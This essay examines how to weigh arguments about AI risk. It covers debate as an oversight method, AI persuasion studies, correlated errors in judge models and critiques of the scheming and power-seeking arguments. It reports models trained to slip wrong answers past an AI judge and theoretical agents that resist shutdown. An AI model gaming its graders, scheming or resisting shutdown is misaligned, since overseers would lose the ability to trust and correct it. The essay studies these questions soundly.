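In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog called the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book "weak at critical junctures". He complained that they often offered a parable or an analogy and then treated their conclusion as certain. He put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%, but he also called the situation very dire and urged many of his readers to look for work in alignment.

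Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. In Harms's view, the review confused the book's thesis, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, with the claim that readers should finish the book more than 90% sure of this. The authors' confidence came from years of looking for solutions and finding none, which a short introduction for the public can't reproduce. Harms thought that a non-expert who came away as pessimistic as the authors would be making a mistake, and that inconclusive evidence was a shortcoming of the evidence the reader had, not of the idea.

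In the discussion that followed, Harms gave the example of someone who guessed, before there were telescopes, that other planets have moons. The guess was true, but nobody at the time could have given a good argument for it. Harms accepted that weak evidence counts against a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts that strong evidence should be available. A reader answered that people who write a whole book will put their best arguments in it. Finding nothing convincing there should therefore lower confidence in the thesis.

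Both positions follow from conservation of expected evidence, but they start from different expectations of the book. Say a reader is 10% confident in the thesis before reading. If they thought the book had an 80% chance of being convincing if its thesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false, finding it unconvincing should lower their confidence to 3%. If they thought those chances were 15% and 10%, because short popular books on such questions rarely convince anyone, their confidence should fall only to 9.5%, but a convincing book would have raised it only to 14%. Harms accepts that a convincing book should also have a small effect, and says that no single book on a controversial topic should make anyone extremely confident.

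Many readers expected more from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, wrote that its title would lead one to expect a book full of evidence. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses disappointment that Yudkowsky, after more than twenty years in the field, did not explain clearly why experts are so worried. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book significantly less coherent than its authors' earlier work. If Collier is right, the book represents their case poorly, so its failure should count for less, and a reader who wants to test the thesis should check the earlier work.

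A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, who had also reviewed the book, said it explains why superintelligence might cause human extinction but hardly tries to explain why its authors are almost certain that it would. The commenter thought they should have warned readers at the start that a short book couldn't do this. A reader who agrees should become less confident that disaster is nearly certain, but needn't become less confident that the risk is serious. Readers who knew little about the subject before may even become more confident that it is.

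Bentham's Bulldog got the review's 2.6% by estimating the chances of five things that could prevent a catastrophe, such as a solution to the alignment problem, and multiplying the chances that each would fail to prevent one. The figure didn't come from the book's failings, so the five estimates would still need defending even if the book were completely refuted.

### How people respond to weak arguments

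A positive reference that mentions only punctuality won't help someone applying to study mathematics. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested this on 95 students at Cardiff University. The students read a university application from an invented pupil called James and rated whether he should get a place to study mathematics. They rated him again after reading that he was punctual and "always did his best to look smart".

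James's ratings fell when his mathematics teacher wrote only a remark about his punctuality. They didn't reliably change when the remark came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher had first praised his mathematical ability at length, the remark raised his ratings. The students were apparently reacting to what the teacher had left out.

Harris and colleagues also asked students how likely the referee would be to say nothing about James's ability if he was a good mathematician, and how likely if he wasn't. Silence should count against James only if it is less likely when he is good than when he isn't. The supporter's bad argument met the same condition, which is why it lowered the reader's confidence from 10% to 3%. Of the 62 students who answered after reading only the weak remark, 58 gave probabilities that met the condition. None of the other four lowered their rating of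 James.

In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied the same inference with a game. Two contestants see five sticks that are hidden from a judge, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wants to convince the judge that the average length is above five inches, and the other that it is below. Each may show the judge one stick.

Suppose the first contestant shows a six-inch stick. If every length is equally likely and the contestant chose the stick at random, the other four should average five inches, and all five should average 5.2. But if the contestant chose the longest of the five, the other four lie between one and six inches and should average 3.5, so all five should average 4.0. In that case, the six-inch stick is evidence that the sticks are short, even though it is longer than five inches.

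Before judging, the 723 participants said which stick from an example set they expected a contestant to show, and about two-thirds expected the strongest. When these people saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's claim was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, so the evidence had backfired. The average was 50.1 among those who didn't expect the strongest stick. Barnett and colleagues didn't assign these expectations, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how attentive they were.

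Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Brown University (2011) describes five experiments by the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman. In one, people estimated how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read about a Senate bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who didn't, although other people rated the credit as evidence in favour of that outcome.

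Two of the experiments used real bets. Participants could take $10 for certain or $30 if a predicted event happened. In one experiment, the event was milk in a fridge spoiling by a given date, and some participants learned that the power had been off for 30 minutes. In the other, the event was Republicans winning the House of Representatives in 2010, and some participants read that a Republican in a close race had won a newspaper's endorsement. This second experiment had 98 participants, according to Scharfenberg (2011) in *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*. In both experiments, people who saw the weak supporting evidence were less willing to bet on the event.

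Fernbach and Sloman's explanation is that people given one cause think only about it and forget the others. When the tax credit isn't mentioned, they come up with better reasons of their own for expecting electric cars. Forgetting the other causes is a mistake, whereas lowering one's opinion of James after faint praise from his teacher is reasonable. But the two explanations are hard to separate completely, since participants may have assumed that the experimenter would have mentioned a longer power cut if there had been one. Sloman thought the effect could be used in politics to undermine an opponent by drawing attention to their weakest argument.

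### How people respond to extra arguments

A long list of arguments is likely to contain some weak ones. According to the LessWrong post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, people tend to judge a conclusion by the average quality of the arguments for it, so fifty passable arguments impress them less than one very good one. The post warned that turning concern about AI risk into a popular movement would lower the average quality of the arguments people hear, which could make the other side seem more reasonable even if the best arguments for concern were very good.

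The evidence there is mostly personal experience. One participant in the discussion had often listed reasons for expecting advanced AI soon, from most to least important, and felt that stopping after two would have been more persuasive. Listeners seized on the first dubious reason and, if they stayed unconvinced, rejected the whole set. The reference for James is a counterexample to simple averaging, because a weak remark after strong praise helped him.

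Another commenter thought that averaging is a bad way to judge arguments but an easy way to judge the person who makes them. A weak argument suggests that its author can't tell good arguments from bad, so their strong-looking argument may have a flaw the listener has missed. This inference is sensible when one person has written the whole list. If the arguments come from many people, as in a popular movement, one person's bad argument is little reason to doubt someone else's good one.

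Even strong arguments can make listeners suspicious if there are more than the occasion needs. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues tested this in *The lady doth protest too much!* with 60 people, who each read 16 invented text-message conversations. In each one, a character told a friend about something they had done and gave either no reasons or four good ones. Some actions were trivial, such as ordering a takeaway, and others were important, such as moving to a new flat. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how favourably the character had expected the friend to view the action, and how favourably the friend would view it now.

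Giving four reasons for a trivial action made participants think that the speaker had expected disapproval, and cut the odds of a higher rating on the first question by about half. This didn't happen with important actions. On the second question, the reasons improved the friend's opinion of important actions but made no clear difference for trivial ones. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that the good reasons and the suspicion they aroused may have cancelled each other out.

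The extra reasons never clearly made the friend's final opinion worse, so the study doesn't show that giving more good reasons can backfire. It compared only four reasons with none, and the best number may lie in between. The friend had also hinted at wanting an explanation for the important actions, while the reasons for trivial actions were unprompted. Readers of a list of arguments about AI risk are more like the friend who wanted an explanation. They already know the subject is controversial, so the length of the list alone gives them little reason to suspect a hidden objection.

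## Machine-written arguments and debate as a test of them

An advocate who spends an hour on each of 200 candidate arguments needs five working weeks to find ten plausible ones to print. Someone reading a tram company's brochure could once reasonably guess that nobody had done this. A language model can now draft 200 arguments for either side in minutes, so that guess is no longer safe, and the ten printed arguments may be practically worthless as evidence.

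Readers can use the same tool themselves, so that they know how many candidates there were. Suppose a reader asks a model for 100 arguments for a conclusion and 100 against it, and checks them all. At the rates used for that advocate, about twenty arguments on the true side should look plausible and about ten on the false side. If the candidates were independent, that lead would favour the true side by more than 3,000 to 1. But one model wrote them all, and if its training data contained far more good writing on one side, it will probably produce better arguments for that side whether or not that side is right.

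### Persuasion by volume

Few people will check 200 arguments, and experiments suggest that people respond more to the number of claims they hear than to their accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

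Conversations with models told simply to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 points. Models told to focus on facts and evidence raised it by 10.6 points, or 27% more, and beat all the other strategies tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using an AI model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When instructed to use facts, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Each conversation therefore contained roughly twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

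The false claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win cash prizes. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

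Later, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. They still lost to the unrestricted AI, but they tied with a version that had to write at human speed and length. That limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Listeners were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers can't tell why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include something that matters to the listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. In each case, a persuader gains by searching for more claims even if the conclusion is false.

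These effects mostly fade. When the researchers recontacted participants after five to ten months, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person was no longer detectable. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also suggests that results from paid conversations may not carry over to ordinary life. But a brief change of mind can still have consequences. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

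### Models that make the same mistakes

Someone who receives a machine-written argument might ask several other models to check it. Their approval is much weaker evidence that the argument is sound if they tend to miss the same flaws.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this tendency with multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

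Models from the same company shared more errors. Accurate models also tended to share more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

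CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and evenly spread over the three wrong options, they would both be right 49% of the time and make the same mistake 3% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, their CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

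Goel and colleagues tested whether strong models share more errors because they miss only the hardest questions, and found that difficulty made little difference. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the overlap, since two models that both answer correctly will appear to make the same mistake wherever the key is wrong.

More recent tests also show large overlaps in models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Errors overlap less between models of unequal strength. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and those of a weaker one with downloadable weights, compared with 0.42 between leading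 models from different companies.

Shared errors also bias models when they grade each other. A judge that has made the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family graded a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

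Invented numbers can illustrate how this affects checking an argument. Suppose each model approves a sound argument 90% of the time. Three flaws in ten are in a blind spot that all the models share, and each model also approves an argument with such a flaw 90% of the time. Each approves arguments with other flaws 20% of the time.

| Models that approve | Likelihood ratio with a shared blind spot | Ratio if their errors were independent |
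|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 51 |

Asking a second model is useful, but the ratio can't exceed 3.3 however many models the reader asks. Choosing models that differ in design or training helps only if they don't share the blind spot. Weighting the votes more cleverly doesn't help much. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the best standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

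A vote also ignores the models' reasons. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, although with so many models some of that is probably luck. The reader can't tell from the votes alone which model to believe. But if the one model that disagrees cites an article of the law that the others overlooked, the reader can look it up, and that objection may deserve more weight than the other fourteen models' agreement.

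### Debate as a test

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems to debate each other, so that each can object to the other's claims. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the more true and useful information. The aim is to let people supervise systems whose work is too complicated for them to judge directly.

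Debate rests on the hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one. If an argument needs every step to hold, a critic can refute it by finding one that fails. The judge then has to check only the steps the critic disputes.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check one. The author divides the argument into ten parts, and the critic picks the part that they claim contains an error. The author divides that part into ten smaller ones, and the critic picks again. After a third round, one step is left for the judge to check. If the argument is sound, that step will be correct even if a dishonest critic chose it. If the argument has a flaw and the critic knows where it is, the critic can lead the judge to it.

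Debate between models helps expose flaws that a model could find but would otherwise have no incentive to mention. It doesn't remove a blind spot that the models share, so they would still accept the same flawed argument.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to stop several tricks, but found that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the critic to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution to it.

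For example, encryption software can quickly show that a large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose two debaters have both run such a test on a number and know that it isn't prime, but one has to argue that it is.

The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, because the number isn't prime, but can't tell which. Anyone who could reliably pick the right range could keep dividing it until they found a factor, and no one knows a practical way to factor large enough numbers on an ordinary computer. If only one range contains a factor, the honest debater has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so the judge will almost certainly check a true claim and side with the dishonest debater.

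Neither debater knows where the factor is, so neither can locate the flaw, but under these rules only the honest debater loses for failing to find it.

The judge shouldn't believe a critic just for saying that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument with 1,000 steps. In both cases the judge would see a long argument, a critic who can't find the flaw, and one step that holds. Always siding with the author would let obfuscated arguments win, while always siding with the critic would mean that no long argument could win. For prime numbers, the judge can run the quick test too, but most disputed questions have no such test.

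A reader of a long technical case is in a similar position. Someone who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only 37% sure that all of them are correct. The reader can therefore find no flaw in any particular step and still consistently think that the argument probably contains one.

### Estimates instead of accusations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the critic's task. One debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The rules reward the debaters in every round.

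In the prime number example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Across 1,000 ranges, the estimator would then expect about one factor, so the estimates don't support the conclusion that the number is prime. To win, the prover would have to show that some estimates are substantially wrong. But a prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't tell which ones to challenge, so the prover's ignorance now helps the honest side.

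This relies on *computational indistinguishability*. The estimates can be imperfect as long as the prover can't tell them apart from the truth with the computing power available. The honest debater then needs about as much computing power as the opponent and doesn't have to solve a problem that neither of them can solve.

The result depends on a *stability assumption*. Roughly, a true conclusion must have at least one argument whose outcome barely changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps fails this condition, because lowering the probability of every step from 100% to 99.9% lowers that of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An estimator could add that small doubt to every step of a sound proof, and the prover would gain very little by correcting the probability of any one step.

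Now suppose the conclusion is that most of 1,000 households own a car, and the evidence is a separate record for each household. If 700 records show a car, lowering each record's probability of being right by 0.1 percentage points changes the expected number of households with a car by less than one. This argument is stable because no single record matters much, and small doubts about all of them don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

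The protocol therefore protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but a true conclusion may lose if all the arguments for it are fragile. We don't know how many important questions have stable arguments. A reader can apply the same test to any long argument by slightly lowering the probability of every step and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

### How well judges do

Early experiments gave mixed results, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about a text. Debate did help in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. A 2024 study found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer without a debate when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

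More recent experiments compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for a randomly assigned answer and is therefore wrong about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose their 507 participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In both, AI models argued and people judged between two answers.

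| Experiment | Judges' accuracy before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The single adviser did harm by talking people out of correct answers. In 140 sessions of Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of these sessions.

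In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who judged debates were right 57.6% of the time. That was a large improvement from a low starting point, but they were still unreliable, since guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate didn't improve accuracy.

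The results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their answers. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time.

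*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In the experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic assessed the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

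Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the later rounds of debate made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism provided most of the benefit. A reader with little time could therefore ask one model for the strongest specific objection to an argument and check that objection, instead of staging a debate.

Judges also respond to things that have nothing to do with the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only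 those manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect of a typical attempt may be smaller.

Training can teach a model to exploit such weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early runs the critic's objections kept getting longer, until the critic won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors.

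### Debates before an audience

Human debaters used this tactic long before AI critics did. In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott named it the Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, a creationist who raised more points in a debate than his opponents could answer. The tactic works because making a bad point usually takes less time than refuting it.

Suppose each speaker in a debate has ten minutes, and a point takes ten seconds to make and a minute to refute. The first speaker can make sixty points, and the second can answer only ten. Fifty would go unanswered even if all sixty were bad, so the lack of a reply is almost no evidence that they are good. If the first speaker had made only two points and the second had ignored one, the lack of a reply would be much stronger evidence for it.

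Written exchanges have no time limit, but readers have limited patience, and a language model can add points faster than any person can answer them. The elite debaters who faced AI had this problem, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that restricting the AI's speed and length removed its advantage. A limit on the number of points would be fairer to complicated arguments than a limit on words, because it would make debaters choose their best points but still let them explain each one.

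Audience votes are a poor guide to which side had the better arguments. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The share of the audience who agreed that there was a threat fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because they had gained support.

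The side that starts with fewer supporters has an advantage under this rule, because it has more people to win over and fewer to lose. If one person in ten on each side had switched at random, support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, which is almost exactly the result in Toronto.

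## Shared sources in the case that AI is dangerous

The six arguments for the tram line fell into three groups, and all six relied on one premise, the builder's price. A reader can map the ten arguments on AI Impacts' list in the same way. The last three columns mark the premises each argument depends on, including unstated ones.

| Argument | What it claims | AI doesn't act as people would want | Superior ability brings control | Laws, treaties and defences fail |
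|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare gain the power to achieve them | yes | yes | |
| 2. Second species | People dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will dominate people in the same way | yes | yes | |
| 3. Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | yes | yes | |
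| 4. Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | yes | | |
| 5. Human non-alignment | AI lets some people impose a future that most others would find catastrophic | | | yes |
| 6. Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | | | yes |
| 7. Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | yes | | |
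| 8. Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies kinds of competition that harm everyone involved | | | yes |
| 9. Large impacts | AI will change the world greatly, and great changes bring great risks | | | |
| 10. Expert opinion | Typical experts often put the chance of such a disaster at 0.4% to 5% | | | |

Five arguments depend on AI acting in ways people wouldn't want, though only the first makes this explicit. In the second, AI dominates people as people dominate animals, but that would not be a catastrophe if AI used its position exactly as people wished. The argument from speed also loses most of its force if people have AI systems that reliably act for them while they sleep. A dependable method of alignment would therefore defeat or badly weaken all five.

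The first three arguments also share a narrower premise, that superior ability tends to bring control. AI Impacts lists similar counterarguments to each, including that people mostly keep companies in check even though companies are more competent than any individual, and that powerful countries seldom wipe out weaker ones. If superior ability often fails to bring control, all three arguments are weaker.

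The arguments from human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and multi-agent dynamics are about misuse and conflict, and don't require AI to have aims of its own. A perfectly obedient system could still help someone make a plague. Reliable alignment might even strengthen the argument from human non-alignment, because an obedient AI is more useful to a would-be dictator. All three arguments assume that existing restraints on people won't keep up with AI. One commenter on the list expected AI to improve those restraints, for example by spotting missile trucks in satellite images or inspecting weapons laboratories without leaking their secrets.

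The last two arguments don't describe how AI would lead to disaster. AI Impacts notes that electricity also has large impacts, yet people don't consider power companies an existential risk. Expert opinion is persuasive mostly because of the experts' reasons, many of which are presumably among the other nine arguments.

That leaves two main groups. If each argument has a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying all ten gives 1,024 to 1, while counting each group as one argument gives 4 to 1. The lower figure understates the evidence from the group of five a little, because its members could still fail separately. But for the narrower claim that AI itself will take control, the arguments about misuse don't count, and the ratio is nearer to 2 to 1.

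Every argument except the last also assumes that AI will become powerful enough to matter on this scale. The table omits this premise, the counterpart of the builder's price, because including it would put nearly every argument in one group. Readers can check the premise against test results, however, which don't depend on any of the listed arguments and have repeatedly exceeded forecasts.

AI Impacts also names people who have discussed the arguments favourably, so we can add a rough column for sources. It mentions thirteen people a total of twenty times. Five of them (Joe Carlsmith, Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Nick Bostrom) account for twelve mentions, ten of which are for the first four arguments. The three supporters of the argument from catastrophic tools, Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Yoshua Bengio, appear nowhere else on the list. Robin Hanson, the only supporter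 listed for the argument from competition, also appears just once, and he rejects the main case for AI risk. These names are only examples, but they suggest that the two groups of arguments have partly separate sources as well as separate premises.

### Turner's charge

In 2024 Alex Turner, an AI researcher with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, argued that much of the first group comes from the single mistake of concluding that reinforcement learning creates a system that seeks reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, a grader gives the result a score, called a reward, and the training process adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

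Turner found it in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the founding books of the field. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that tries to maximise a reward signal, and that a clever enough system would therefore tend to seize control of the signal. Turner replied that in modern methods the reward roughly sets how strongly training reinforces what the model has just done. His earlier essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of rewarding a system for picking up litter. The reward strengthens the parts of the system that recognise and pursue litter, and this doesn't require the system to care about the reward.

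Turner blamed the vocabulary for some of this. If researchers had never called the signal "reward", he thought, fewer people would assume that a model wants it. He also thought this confusion was a flaw shared by research on detecting deception, training methods such as debate, and proposals for regulation. He said it had led him to spend thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking.

His second target was the *counting argument* for scheming, which Carlsmith set out in a 2023 report. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave well until training ends. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

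Turner quoted a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, such pairs, and 19,999 possible sums. The network saw only 992 of the pairs. The number of ways to answer all 100 million problems that get those 992 right is

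19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

Almost all of these give nonsense on the problems the network hasn't seen. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets even half of them right. The network learned to add, though anyone who reasoned by counting would have been practically certain it would fail.

Training adjusts millions of internal settings, called parameters, a little at a time, and far more combinations of settings produce some answer tables than others. Counting tables fails here because it treats them all as equally likely. Reviving the counting argument would require estimating how much of the space of settings leads to scheming, and Turner thought nobody knew enough to do this.

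His claim covered only models that learn by predicting text and then receive a light round of reinforcement learning from human ratings. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own, and he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy or that scheming is impossible. He did worry about people giving AI agents large projects, competitive pressure to automate decisions, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power. Most of these worries belong to the second group on the map, which his criticism doesn't affect.

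### What the defenders said

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions (answer tables) is invalid, but said his own arguments had always either counted parameter settings or used a mathematical measure that favours short computer programs. Turner replied that Hubinger himself accepted that nobody understands the space of settings well enough, and that the measure based on short programs has even less to do with neural networks. Another participant quoted an earlier talk in which Hubinger said he usually meant either the settings or the functions. Hubinger may have had the better version in mind all along, but that version still lacks the estimate it needs.

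Carlsmith's report had already separated a strict counting argument from a hazy one. In the hazy version, training seems able to produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone gives a reason to dismiss it. The addition example doesn't refute this version, which is only a reason not to start near zero. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models capable of it and trained by standard methods.

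Other critics questioned how much would follow even if Turner was right. One said that the counting argument had contributed almost nothing to their belief, which rested mainly on the intuition that scheming would be useful for a wide range of goals. Another asked why Turner thought scheming so unlikely to begin with.

A third commenter linked to several earlier exchanges about the counting argument, but warned readers that the links weren't independent evidence and that their number shouldn't persuade anyone. The commenter also asked about a kind of training that Turner had set aside, in which a model goes through very long reinforcement learning on varied tasks, rewarded only for outcomes, until it learns to pursue goals in general. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though he didn't think it would obviously end in disaster.

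People also disagreed about what Bostrom had meant. Some older forms of reinforcement learning build a system that predicts future reward and picks actions accordingly, and programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, search ahead for winning moves. One critic thought Bostrom's description fitted these systems well enough. Turner didn't accept that even AlphaZero has reward as its goal.

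### The same count in a second argument

The intuition that scheming would be useful for many goals is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means help achieve very different goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) examines the best-known attempt to prove instrumental convergence, a set of theorems that Turner and others published in 2021.

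The theorems concern an agent that moves between states, each of which gives some reward. In one example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers more options, or shut itself down for good. If it values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, it will shut down. If the 3 is swapped with the value of a state in the room on the right, it will go right. Turner and his co-authors proved that, for any set of values, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states favour going right as favour shutting down. They suggested that capable agents would therefore tend to resist being switched off, and conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense.

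Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and the rearranged values are little evidence of what those are. Suppose someone would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values they place on these two options would make them a robber, but it doesn't follow that they narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime without making crime any more likely.

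His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers the most options, so by the theorem most rearrangements favour going there. Either agents would go, which gives the danger an easy fix, or they would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off. In the second case, counting states was never a good guide to how they would treat shutdown.

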